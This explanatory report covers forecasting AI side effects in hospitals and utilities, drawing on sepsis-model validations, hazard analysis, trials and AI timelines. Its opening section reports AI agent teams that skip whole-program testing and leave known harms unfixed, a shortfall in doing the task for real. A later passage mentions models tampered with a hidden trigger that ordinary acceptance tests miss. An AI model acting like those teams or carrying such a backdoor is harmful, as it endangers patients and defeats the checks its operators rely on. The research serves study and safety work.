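Most software follows steps set by its developers, but AI agents choose their own. An agent may take different actions in response to the same request on different days, so nobody can check every possible sequence of actions beforehand. Developers can log everything an agent does and run it many times in a simulator, but they often test agents one at a time, and a group can behave quite differently.

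In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of the 100 had sepsis, the program could not meet both goals, and the agents had to decide which one to miss.

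The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders that all ran on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 16 or 17 fewer of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A hospital could not have predicted the sepsis result from the single agent's score, the model's general ability or the team's performance on the other task.

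Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent finishes its own part and none takes charge of the whole. Teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did and were less likely to fix a harm they had found. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. The difference shrank to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

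That fits the explanation but does not prove it. The AI that labelled these behaviours had access to the outcome of each run, so hindsight could have biased its labels, although it had instructions to rely only on quotations from the logs. The same behaviours explained the gap less well on the news task.

The sepsis teams returned to the level of a single agent when one agent was made responsible for safety and the manager also wrote a safety specification. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably have this effect. The study covers only Anthropic's models. It also counts a program as safer if it catches more sepsis at a higher cost, even though a team that kept to the budget was following one of its two instructions.

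The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* all worked towards one goal. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different person. The simulated clinic's calendar was full, so an agent with an urgent patient had to move somebody's routine appointment and then rebook that person. The researchers compared teams of 17 to 52 agents with a single coordinator handling every call.

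The gap between the coordinator and the team depended heavily on how the information arrived. When each patient explained everything in one call, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 96.8% of cases as coordinator and 92.8% as a team. When the same kind of information came out over several calls, it succeeded in 92.6% as coordinator and 56.9% as a team. A clinic that tested the team only with complete calls would have expected a gap of 4 points, far below the gap of about 36 points that occurred when patients gave information over several calls.

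Teams of Claude Opus 5 sometimes failed patients even when an agent had the necessary information. Among failures where the patient's information had come in over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. Across both kinds of scenario, Opus 5 teams did 11.5 points better when the agents could not message one another. Better instructions, such as never to offer an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised those teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator's success rate was 84.3%, but apparently without the extra instructions, so this doesn't show that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed coordinator.

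Testing groups also takes a lot of computation. *Worse Together* turned 74 of its scenarios into a public benchmark, and running one Opus 5 team through all of them once uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

AI agents that reason alike can make one another worse off even when each makes a sensible choice. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 50 GPT agents a routing tip and warned them that others might follow it. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44. A forecast based on human drivers would have wrongly predicted that the agents would move to the emptier road.

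One remedy may be to make the agents less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. Groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. In two of the models, the agents picked each service about as often either way, so the gain came from the agents no longer making the same choice at the same time. Grid engineers stagger battery responses for a similar reason.

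### How much time there will be to learn

Forecasters also disagree about the pace of change, which determines how much hospitals and utilities can learn from early results. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make testing faster rather than treating that delay as fixed. *AI as Normal Technology* gives another reason to expect slow adoption where safety matters: developers struggle to test complex models for all the conditions in which people will use them.

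If they are right, hospitals will have time for staged deployments, and the history of order entry is a fair guide to the pace of adoption. The fast spread of AI note-takers counts somewhat against this view, because it shows that organisations can move fast when a tool is worthwhile and the danger looks small. Adopting AI slowly also doesn't protect a hospital from effects that begin elsewhere, such as AI finding a flaw in software the hospital already runs.

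The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Their main evidence comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI, which estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

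The group's forecasts have been both too slow and too fast. In August 2026, even its most aggressive model assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration the group now infers. Its scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. These errors are a reason to put wide margins around any predicted date, but not to assume that change will be slow.

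Both sides could be right about laboratories and still disagree about hospitals, because they differ on whether AI that can do an expert's work would still have to wait for boards, regulators and trials. The Norwegian colonoscopy study ran for more than three and a half years. If suppliers replace their models every six months, a study of that length covers about seven generations of product, and most of its results describe tools no longer sold. Under the faster forecast, hospitals would have to rely more on tests before deployment and on measures that limit damage whatever its cause.

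Forecasters could usefully track how long after a laboratory releases a new AI ability hospitals let AI use it without a doctor's approval. If that delay falls from years to months, the need for organisational change is no longer slowing adoption much.

### Utilities and the internet

Pendleton and colleagues think utilities are adopting AI the way they adopted the internet in the 1990s. They want safeguards now, while they are still cheap, because they expect AI to become hard to remove. Enough time has passed since the 1990s to test the comparison.

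*Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution*, by Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, says that industrial controls moved from isolated to internet-style networks over about 30 years, with much of the change in the last ten. Utilities had good reasons for the change, and Bartol, Coden and colleagues at the consultancy BCG listed a real-time view of power cuts and smartphone apps for customers. Both required connecting previously isolated control systems to office networks. Much of the older equipment carried out any correctly formatted command, because its designers assumed that only the utility's staff could send one. Such equipment lasts for decades, so the weakness remained after that assumption stopped being true.

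The shared mechanism would be that a utility gets the convenience at once and the harm comes later, when going back has become expensive. The early part of the comparison holds up well, since AI also offers quick savings. Serious harm from the earlier change took a long time to appear. The first blackout that investigators publicly attributed to a cyberattack hit Ukraine in December 2015, some twenty years after utilities began to connect their systems to networks. A forecaster who checked in 2010 would have found plenty of warnings but no such blackout. A short record without AI-caused blackouts is therefore weak evidence of safety.

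A utility can switch off an AI program in an afternoon, whereas replacing thousands of pump controllers takes years. But the utility may not be able to get back the experienced operators it has lost, and without them a control room can't easily return to manual control. The claim about a closing window therefore depends more on staffing than on software.

Comparing AI to internet connections leaves out effects that need no attacker. Harm from an internet connection normally requires someone hostile and skilled at the other end. BlueDot's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* notes that the Ukraine attackers spent more than six months inside the network to prepare a 30-minute strike, and that Triton, a malicious program, took two years. An AI controller can open the wrong switch without an attacker, and AI note-takers have raised concerns about medical bills with no attacker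 involved.

Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that AI makes long-known weaknesses in utilities easier to exploit, and cites a newspaper report that hackers backed by Iran caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. Sharma and Pursiainen add that an attacker could tamper with a model so that it works normally until a hidden trigger appears. A utility's ordinary acceptance test would not detect this tampering.

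The net harm from connecting utilities to the internet is also less clear than a warning implies. The phrase "deluge of cyber threats" describes attempted attacks, and weather still causes far more power cuts than hackers do. Faster repairs after storms may well have prevented more hours of lost supply than attacks have caused. The history supports building in security early, but it doesn't show that utilities should have stayed offline.

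### A test for any comparison

Before relying on a past case, a forecaster can name the mechanism it shares with the AI deployment, check that the conditions for that mechanism are present, and write down what would count against the comparison.

| Past case | Shared mechanism | Conditions to check | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order entry in Pittsburgh | An added step delays urgent treatment | Staff must wait for the tool and have no way around it | Urgent drugs arrive no later during a trial on a few wards |
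| Boeing 737 MAX | Designers rely on people to catch a fault | One bad reading can make the tool act, and also sets off other alarms | Staff correct the fault in time in a simulator with every alarm sounding |
| Flash Crash | Programs react to one another | Many programs use the same signal and act faster than people can | Many copies, running together in a simulator, settle down |
| Utilities and the internet | Early convenience makes retreat expensive | The utility gives up staff or equipment it would need without AI | Operators still run the plant by hand in regular drills |

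The entries in the last column need numbers before the trial starts. A hospital might decide that the Pittsburgh comparison fails if the average wait for an urgent drug rises by less than one minute over 500 patients. Without a figure, someone who believes in the comparison can call any delay a confirmation. A comparison that passes this test gives the hospital a reason to measure one thing rather than another, but it doesn't give a probability.

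Some comparisons hold for one kind of AI but not another. Cane toads did so much damage partly because nobody could remove them after their release. The comparison fails for a model that runs only on its supplier's servers, because the supplier can switch it off. It fits better for a model that people have downloaded, because nobody can collect all the copies. Toads also bred without help, and a developer can test before release whether an AI agent can copy itself to new computers.

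## How well forecasting methods have worked

Past cases can suggest which side effects to look for, and hospitals and utilities can also examine the new tool itself. They can list its possible failures, test it on old records, simulate it, ask experts about it, or try it at a few sites. Researchers have checked how well each of these methods works, though more often for direct effects than for side effects.

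### Failure mode and effects analysis

*Hazard analysis* is a structured search for what could go wrong. Hospitals mostly use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which is also common in the aerospace and car industries. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the procedure. Staff from several professions map a process and list the ways each step could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability and detectability, where a detectability score of 10 means staff are least likely to notice the failure. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and fix the failures with the highest numbers first.

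Suppose a hospital wants fewer alerts from its sepsis alarm, so it plans to silence repeat alerts for eight hours. One row of its analysis might be:

| Step | Failure | Effect | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence repeat alerts | Patient gets worse and no new alert sounds | Antibiotics start late | 8 | 5 | 7 | 280 |

On the scales in Shebl and colleagues' study, a severity of 8 means a major injury and a probability of 5 means about one case every six months. The team might decide to have the alarm sound again if the patient's score jumps. If that lowers the detectability score to 3, the risk priority number falls to 120.

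Multiplying the severity, probability and detectability scores is mathematically unsound because they are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. A rare fatal failure (severity 10, probability 2, detectability 2) and a nuisance that happens twice a year (severity 2, probability 5, detectability 4) both score 40.

Separate teams also find different hazards. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) summarises an experiment in which two English hospital teams analysed the same process, the use of two antibiotics. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. The teams did not agree on the five most urgent failures, and their total risk scores were 1,165 and 4,518.

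The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many failures both teams missed. If they searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, there were about 50 × 50 ÷ 17 = 147 failures in all. The teams listed 83 different ones between them, so they missed about 64. This estimate is too low if both teams tended to find the same obvious failures, and too high if they described some of the same failures in different words.

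Shebl and colleagues then compared the lists with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, which neither team had thought of. The teams expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents expected them about once a year. Staff leave many incidents unreported, so the teams' estimates may be at least as accurate.

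FMEA can therefore make first-grade predictions, which name an effect, but it misses many effects. Its probability scores are too unreliable to use as second-grade forecasts. The method is also slow. Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours of staff time per analysis. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 analyses in six months but completed only eight, mostly for lack of time.

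### System-theoretic process analysis

An FMEA team starts from a step that fails. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed in the late 2000s, starts from the harm that people want to prevent. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes four stages, which a hospital could apply to a sepsis alarm like this:

1. The team names a loss, such as a death from untreated sepsis, and a hazard that could lead to it, such as a septic patient going six hours without antibiotics.
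2. It draws a diagram of who controls what. The alarm alerts the nurse, the nurse calls the doctor, and the doctor orders the drug. Test results go back to all three.
3. It asks how each action could become unsafe, because someone omits it, takes it unnecessarily or takes it at the wrong time.
4. It works out why that could happen.

For example, a doctor who has come to trust the alarm may take its silence to mean that the patient is well. An FMEA team could overlook this because no step has failed in the usual sense. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* therefore uses STPA to find risks from over-reliance and misunderstanding as well as technical faults. But an STPA team whose diagram covers only the ward will not find an effect that passes through an insurer or a cloud supplier.

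STPA has not clearly performed better than similar methods when tested. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) compared it with two other methods that examine whole systems. Analysts found the most risks with STPA. But with all three methods, their results agreed only weakly to moderately with a reference analysis and with their own results when they repeated the analysis.

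*Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* reports that individual analysts did poorly with one of the other methods, but that their pooled results were significantly better. A hospital could therefore have several people list possible harms separately and then meet to combine their lists, although the result will also include more harms that never happen.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

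A hospital can test a risk model on past patients, because it already knows what happened to them. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUC of 0.63, which they reported in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

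In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh says that Epic used a different definition of sepsis and that its analysis was not wrong. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the illness from when a doctor intervened. The model also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. If a doctor orders antibiotics at noon and the risk score jumps at 12:15, the prediction is correct but gives the doctor no new information. Singh's team excluded alerts that came after doctors had acted. The model identified only 183 septic patients whom doctors had not treated in time, or 7% of all septic patients.

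Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the outside tests of several Epic models. Epic's figure was higher for all five models with more than one outside study:

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUC | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
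| Death, for planning end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Some of these gaps reflect differences between patients. Two of the three outside studies of the end-of-life model covered only people with cancer, and the third, of adults aged 65 or older, found an AUC of 0.82. A model's average performance in outside tests can also be a poor forecast of its performance at a particular hospital. The sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across the 11 sites.

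Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in live use at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so the developer's figure was a fair guide this time.

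The new version still raises many false alarms. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for every one that came within 12 hours before sepsis began. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all cases at Michigan.

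The AUC also depends on the method of counting. The range of 0.82 to 0.92 comes from counting each hospital stay once. When Wong and colleagues counted every score separately and checked whether sepsis followed at any point in the stay, the AUC was between 0.72 and 0.83. The lower range is closer to what a nurse faces, since the nurse has to respond to one score at a time.

Testing a model on past data can reach the second grade of prediction for its accuracy if the definitions are right and the patients are local. It can't reveal side effects, because nobody in the old records was reacting to the model. Wong and colleagues tested the model in live use but did not measure whether it saved lives.

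### Simulation

A simulation can include people's reactions only if its builders know what those reactions are. Grid simulations are best at predicting physical effects. Engineers can calculate how current will shift if any one line fails, and check thousands of such failures before they happen, but the results are only as accurate as the description of the equipment.

On 10 August 1996 a blackout cut power to about 7.5 million customers in western North America. Power swings had grown until the grid broke apart, but when engineers replayed the event in their standard computer model, the swings died away. Dmitry Kosterev, Carson Taylor and William Mittelstadt reproduced the blackout in 1999 only after correcting how the model represented customers' motors and several automatic controls. Missing voltage readings similarly limited the checks before the Iberian blackout.

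Hospital simulations usually represent patients who arrive at random and wait for beds, staff or machines. Suppose doctors send four patients an hour to a scanner that can handle five. With random arrivals and scan times, the standard queueing formula gives an average of 1 ÷ (5 − 4) = 1 hour for waiting and scanning. If an AI tool raises capacity to six an hour, the average falls to half an hour. But if doctors respond to the shorter wait by sending five patients an hour, the average returns to one hour. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the benefit depends on how doctors respond, which the hospital may not have measured.

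Chen and colleagues write that AI can practise games such as chess without limit because a computer can simulate the whole game. But they suspect that new kinds of medical care may be impossible to simulate accurately, so researchers have to experiment on real patients. Few hospitals have checked simulations against results. In 2009, Sally Brailsford and colleagues reviewed 342 papers on simulation and modelling in health care and found that only about 5% described a model that anyone had put into practice.

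Simulation can reach at most the second grade of prediction, and only if its assumptions hold. It is most reliable for predicting physical effects on equipment that engineers have measured, and least reliable for predicting how doctors, traders or customers will respond to a tool they have never used.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% since then, and that there is a severe shortage. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*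 adds that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55%, to 400.

In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice depended on many other things. Hinton later said his forecast covered only image analysis, but radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

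Radiologists' caseloads also grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging cheaper and faster. AI would have had to save radiologists a fifth of their time just to keep the number needed the same. The co-founder of one AI company says its product saves close to an hour per shift, or about a tenth of a ten-hour shift.

The forecast may have made the shortage slightly worse. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions. Radiology training often takes five or six years, so if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have begun to fall around 2021, while caseloads were rising.

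### Systematic studies of expert forecasts

Hinton's forecast is famous partly because it failed, so it is a poor guide to how often experts are right. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely. When Richard Albright checked the list in 2002, a panel judged that fewer than half had arrived by the end of the century. But about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, which is some reason for confidence in forecasts about AI's abilities.

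Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasting methods in 2013 and found that experts were best at predicting *whether* a technology would arrive, while quantitative methods such as extending a trend were best at predicting *when*. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

Experts have also underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists put the chance at 8.6% on average, and *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on short-term questions, put it at 2.3%. AI models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Hinton made a different mistake by expecting progress in one of a profession's tasks to change the profession more than it did.

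These studies scored forecasts of whether a technology would arrive or what it could do. Experts can also reach the second grade of prediction for a side effect by giving its probability and size, but they seldom do, so there is little record of how accurate they are.

### Language models as forecasters

Hospitals have begun to use language models for hazard analysis. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* describes a team of medical physicists and software developers who looked for hazards that earlier analyses of a radiotherapy program had missed. Each member chose a language model and wrote their own prompts to find as many new failures as possible. This makes sense given how much pooling their findings helps human analysts, but models trained on the same published lists of hazards may miss the same ones.

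Staff also have to check the models' suggestions. Assessing 200 possible failures at ten minutes each would take about 33 hours. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* reports that professionals rated another radiotherapy assistant as usable. Its developers want better safeguards against invented answers and have yet to test whether it improves risk analysis.

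Language models can also give probabilities. Researchers usually score these with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested, after adjusting for how hard the questions were. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026.

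The institute uses questions whose answers nobody knows yet, since a model might remember the answer to an old one. Those questions will also have clear answers, unlike most warnings about side effects. A clinic could make its warnings testable by replacing "Will the note-taker raise bills?" with "Will the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rise by more than three percentage points by December?" It could then ask both models and its own staff that question and score their answers.

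### Silent trials and randomised roll-outs

In a *silent trial*, a hospital runs a model on current patients but hides the results from staff. *AI as an intervention* recommends this as a safe way to test how a model performs in conditions that differ from its training data. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital service that ran an X-ray tool silently and used the results to choose the tool's settings. A hospital can learn from such a trial how many alerts to expect per day and which wards will get most of them. But it can't observe any side effects, because staff don't see the results and so can't react to them.

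*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites research showing that silent trials vary widely and have no formal guidance. Silent trials can also become impossible once staff depend on a tool. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both versions of the sepsis model silently, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care.

A hospital group can measure how people respond to the tool by running a *stepped-wedge trial*, switching the tool on at a few sites at a time in random order. With eight wards, for example, two might start each month. In the second month, researchers compare the four wards that have the tool with the four that don't, so a bad flu season affects both groups.

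Trials of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a stepped-wedge trial in which about 39% of patients got early treatment whether or not staff could see the alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. In a Thai hospital, an alert cut the median time from 50 minutes to 46. The Thai model's high accuracy (an AUC of 0.93) did not guarantee a large effect, because treatment there was already fast and there was less time to save.

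A hospital that can't randomise which patients get an alert can compare patients just above the alert's threshold with those just below it. The two groups are about equally ill, but only the first triggers the alert. The same review of causal methods describes a hospital alert for deteriorating patients that prompted a nurse and a doctor to confer. Among patients near the threshold, the alert reduced the share who needed more intensive care by 10.4 percentage points. This result doesn't apply to patients far above the threshold, whom staff might have noticed anyway.

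Trials like these can measure the size of common effects that appear quickly at the sites studied. They support second-grade forecasts for similar sites if the researchers measured the right outcomes.

### Rare, slow and sector-wide effects

Suppose a pilot of 1,000 patients ends without a serious event. If the true risk per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is only 5%:

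(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a pilot of 1,000 patients has no serious events, the upper bound on the event rate is 0.3%. If hospitals then use the tool on a million patients a year, that result is compatible with up to 3,000 serious events a year. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would require a pilot of 300,000 patients with no serious events.

This rule assumes that patients' risks are independent and that staff notice every event. In 2012 US government inspectors found that hospital staff had reported only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. If reporting in the pilot were equally incomplete, the bound would rise from 0.3% to about 2%. For a software failure that affects every patient at once, the hospital should count days instead of patients. If a pilot runs for 90 days without an outage, the upper bound is 3.3% per day, or about 12 days with an outage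 per year.

Unlike trials, incident reports let staff describe problems nobody planned to measure. A single report can be enough to identify a new side effect, but reports can't show how common the effect is, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

A pilot may also end before slow effects appear. A three-month trial is too short to show what happens when trainees reach senior rank without ever having worked unaided. Trials can also miss sector-wide effects, because these reach both the hospitals with the tool and those without it. Suppose an AI note-taker raises a hospital's income by 3%, and insurers respond by cutting every hospital's income by 2%. Hospitals with the tool gain 1% and the others lose 2%. A trial would correctly measure the difference of three percentage points but would not detect the cut. To detect it, researchers would need to compare whole regions or follow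 insurers' payments over time.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change before people know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and organisations depend on it that change is slow and expensive.

The original Epic Sepsis Model partly fits this pattern. It was easiest to change in 2018, when few hospitals used it. The Michigan results came three years later, after hundreds had adopted it. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the original. Some may have good reasons for keeping it, since it worked fairly well at one of the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied.

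Collingridge advised people to choose technologies that they can monitor and correct easily, rather than wait for better forecasts. The dilemma is less severe when an effect can be foreseen early or is easy to correct later. For example, sellers were advertising higher revenue from AI note-takers before researchers had measured it, and a hospital can change an alarm's threshold in minutes.

Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for critical infrastructure, in which an AI system gets only the permissions it needs, people approve its important actions, and operators can return to an earlier version. A water company could let AI suggest pump settings for six months before letting it control one pump, and keep the old controller connected. This works only if the company keeps enough experienced staff and those staff practise switching back to it. Some effects also remain after the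 tool is gone, as when a hospital cancels its AI note-taker but can't make insurers restore their old rates.

Chen and colleagues warn against rejecting AI for being imperfect, since humans are imperfect too and people may die while hospitals wait for a perfect tool. Suppose 100 hospitals are considering a tool that has a 95% chance of preventing two deaths per hospital per year and a 5% chance of causing 20 deaths per hospital per year, and it takes six months to find out which. If all the hospitals start at once, they can expect to prevent 95 deaths in those six months and cause 50, a net saving of 45 lives. If only ten start as a precaution, the expected net saving is 4.5 lives, about 40 fewer.

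That calculation assumes that hospitals withdraw a harmful tool as soon as they know it is harmful. If withdrawal takes another two years, a full launch adds an expected 200 deaths, which changes the expected result from 45 lives saved to 155 lost. A launch in ten hospitals would lose an expected 15.5 lives. Even with immediate withdrawal, a full launch does more harm than good in the first six months if the tool has more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. Hospitals can rarely estimate that chance well, but they can find out how long withdrawal takes by practising it before the launch.
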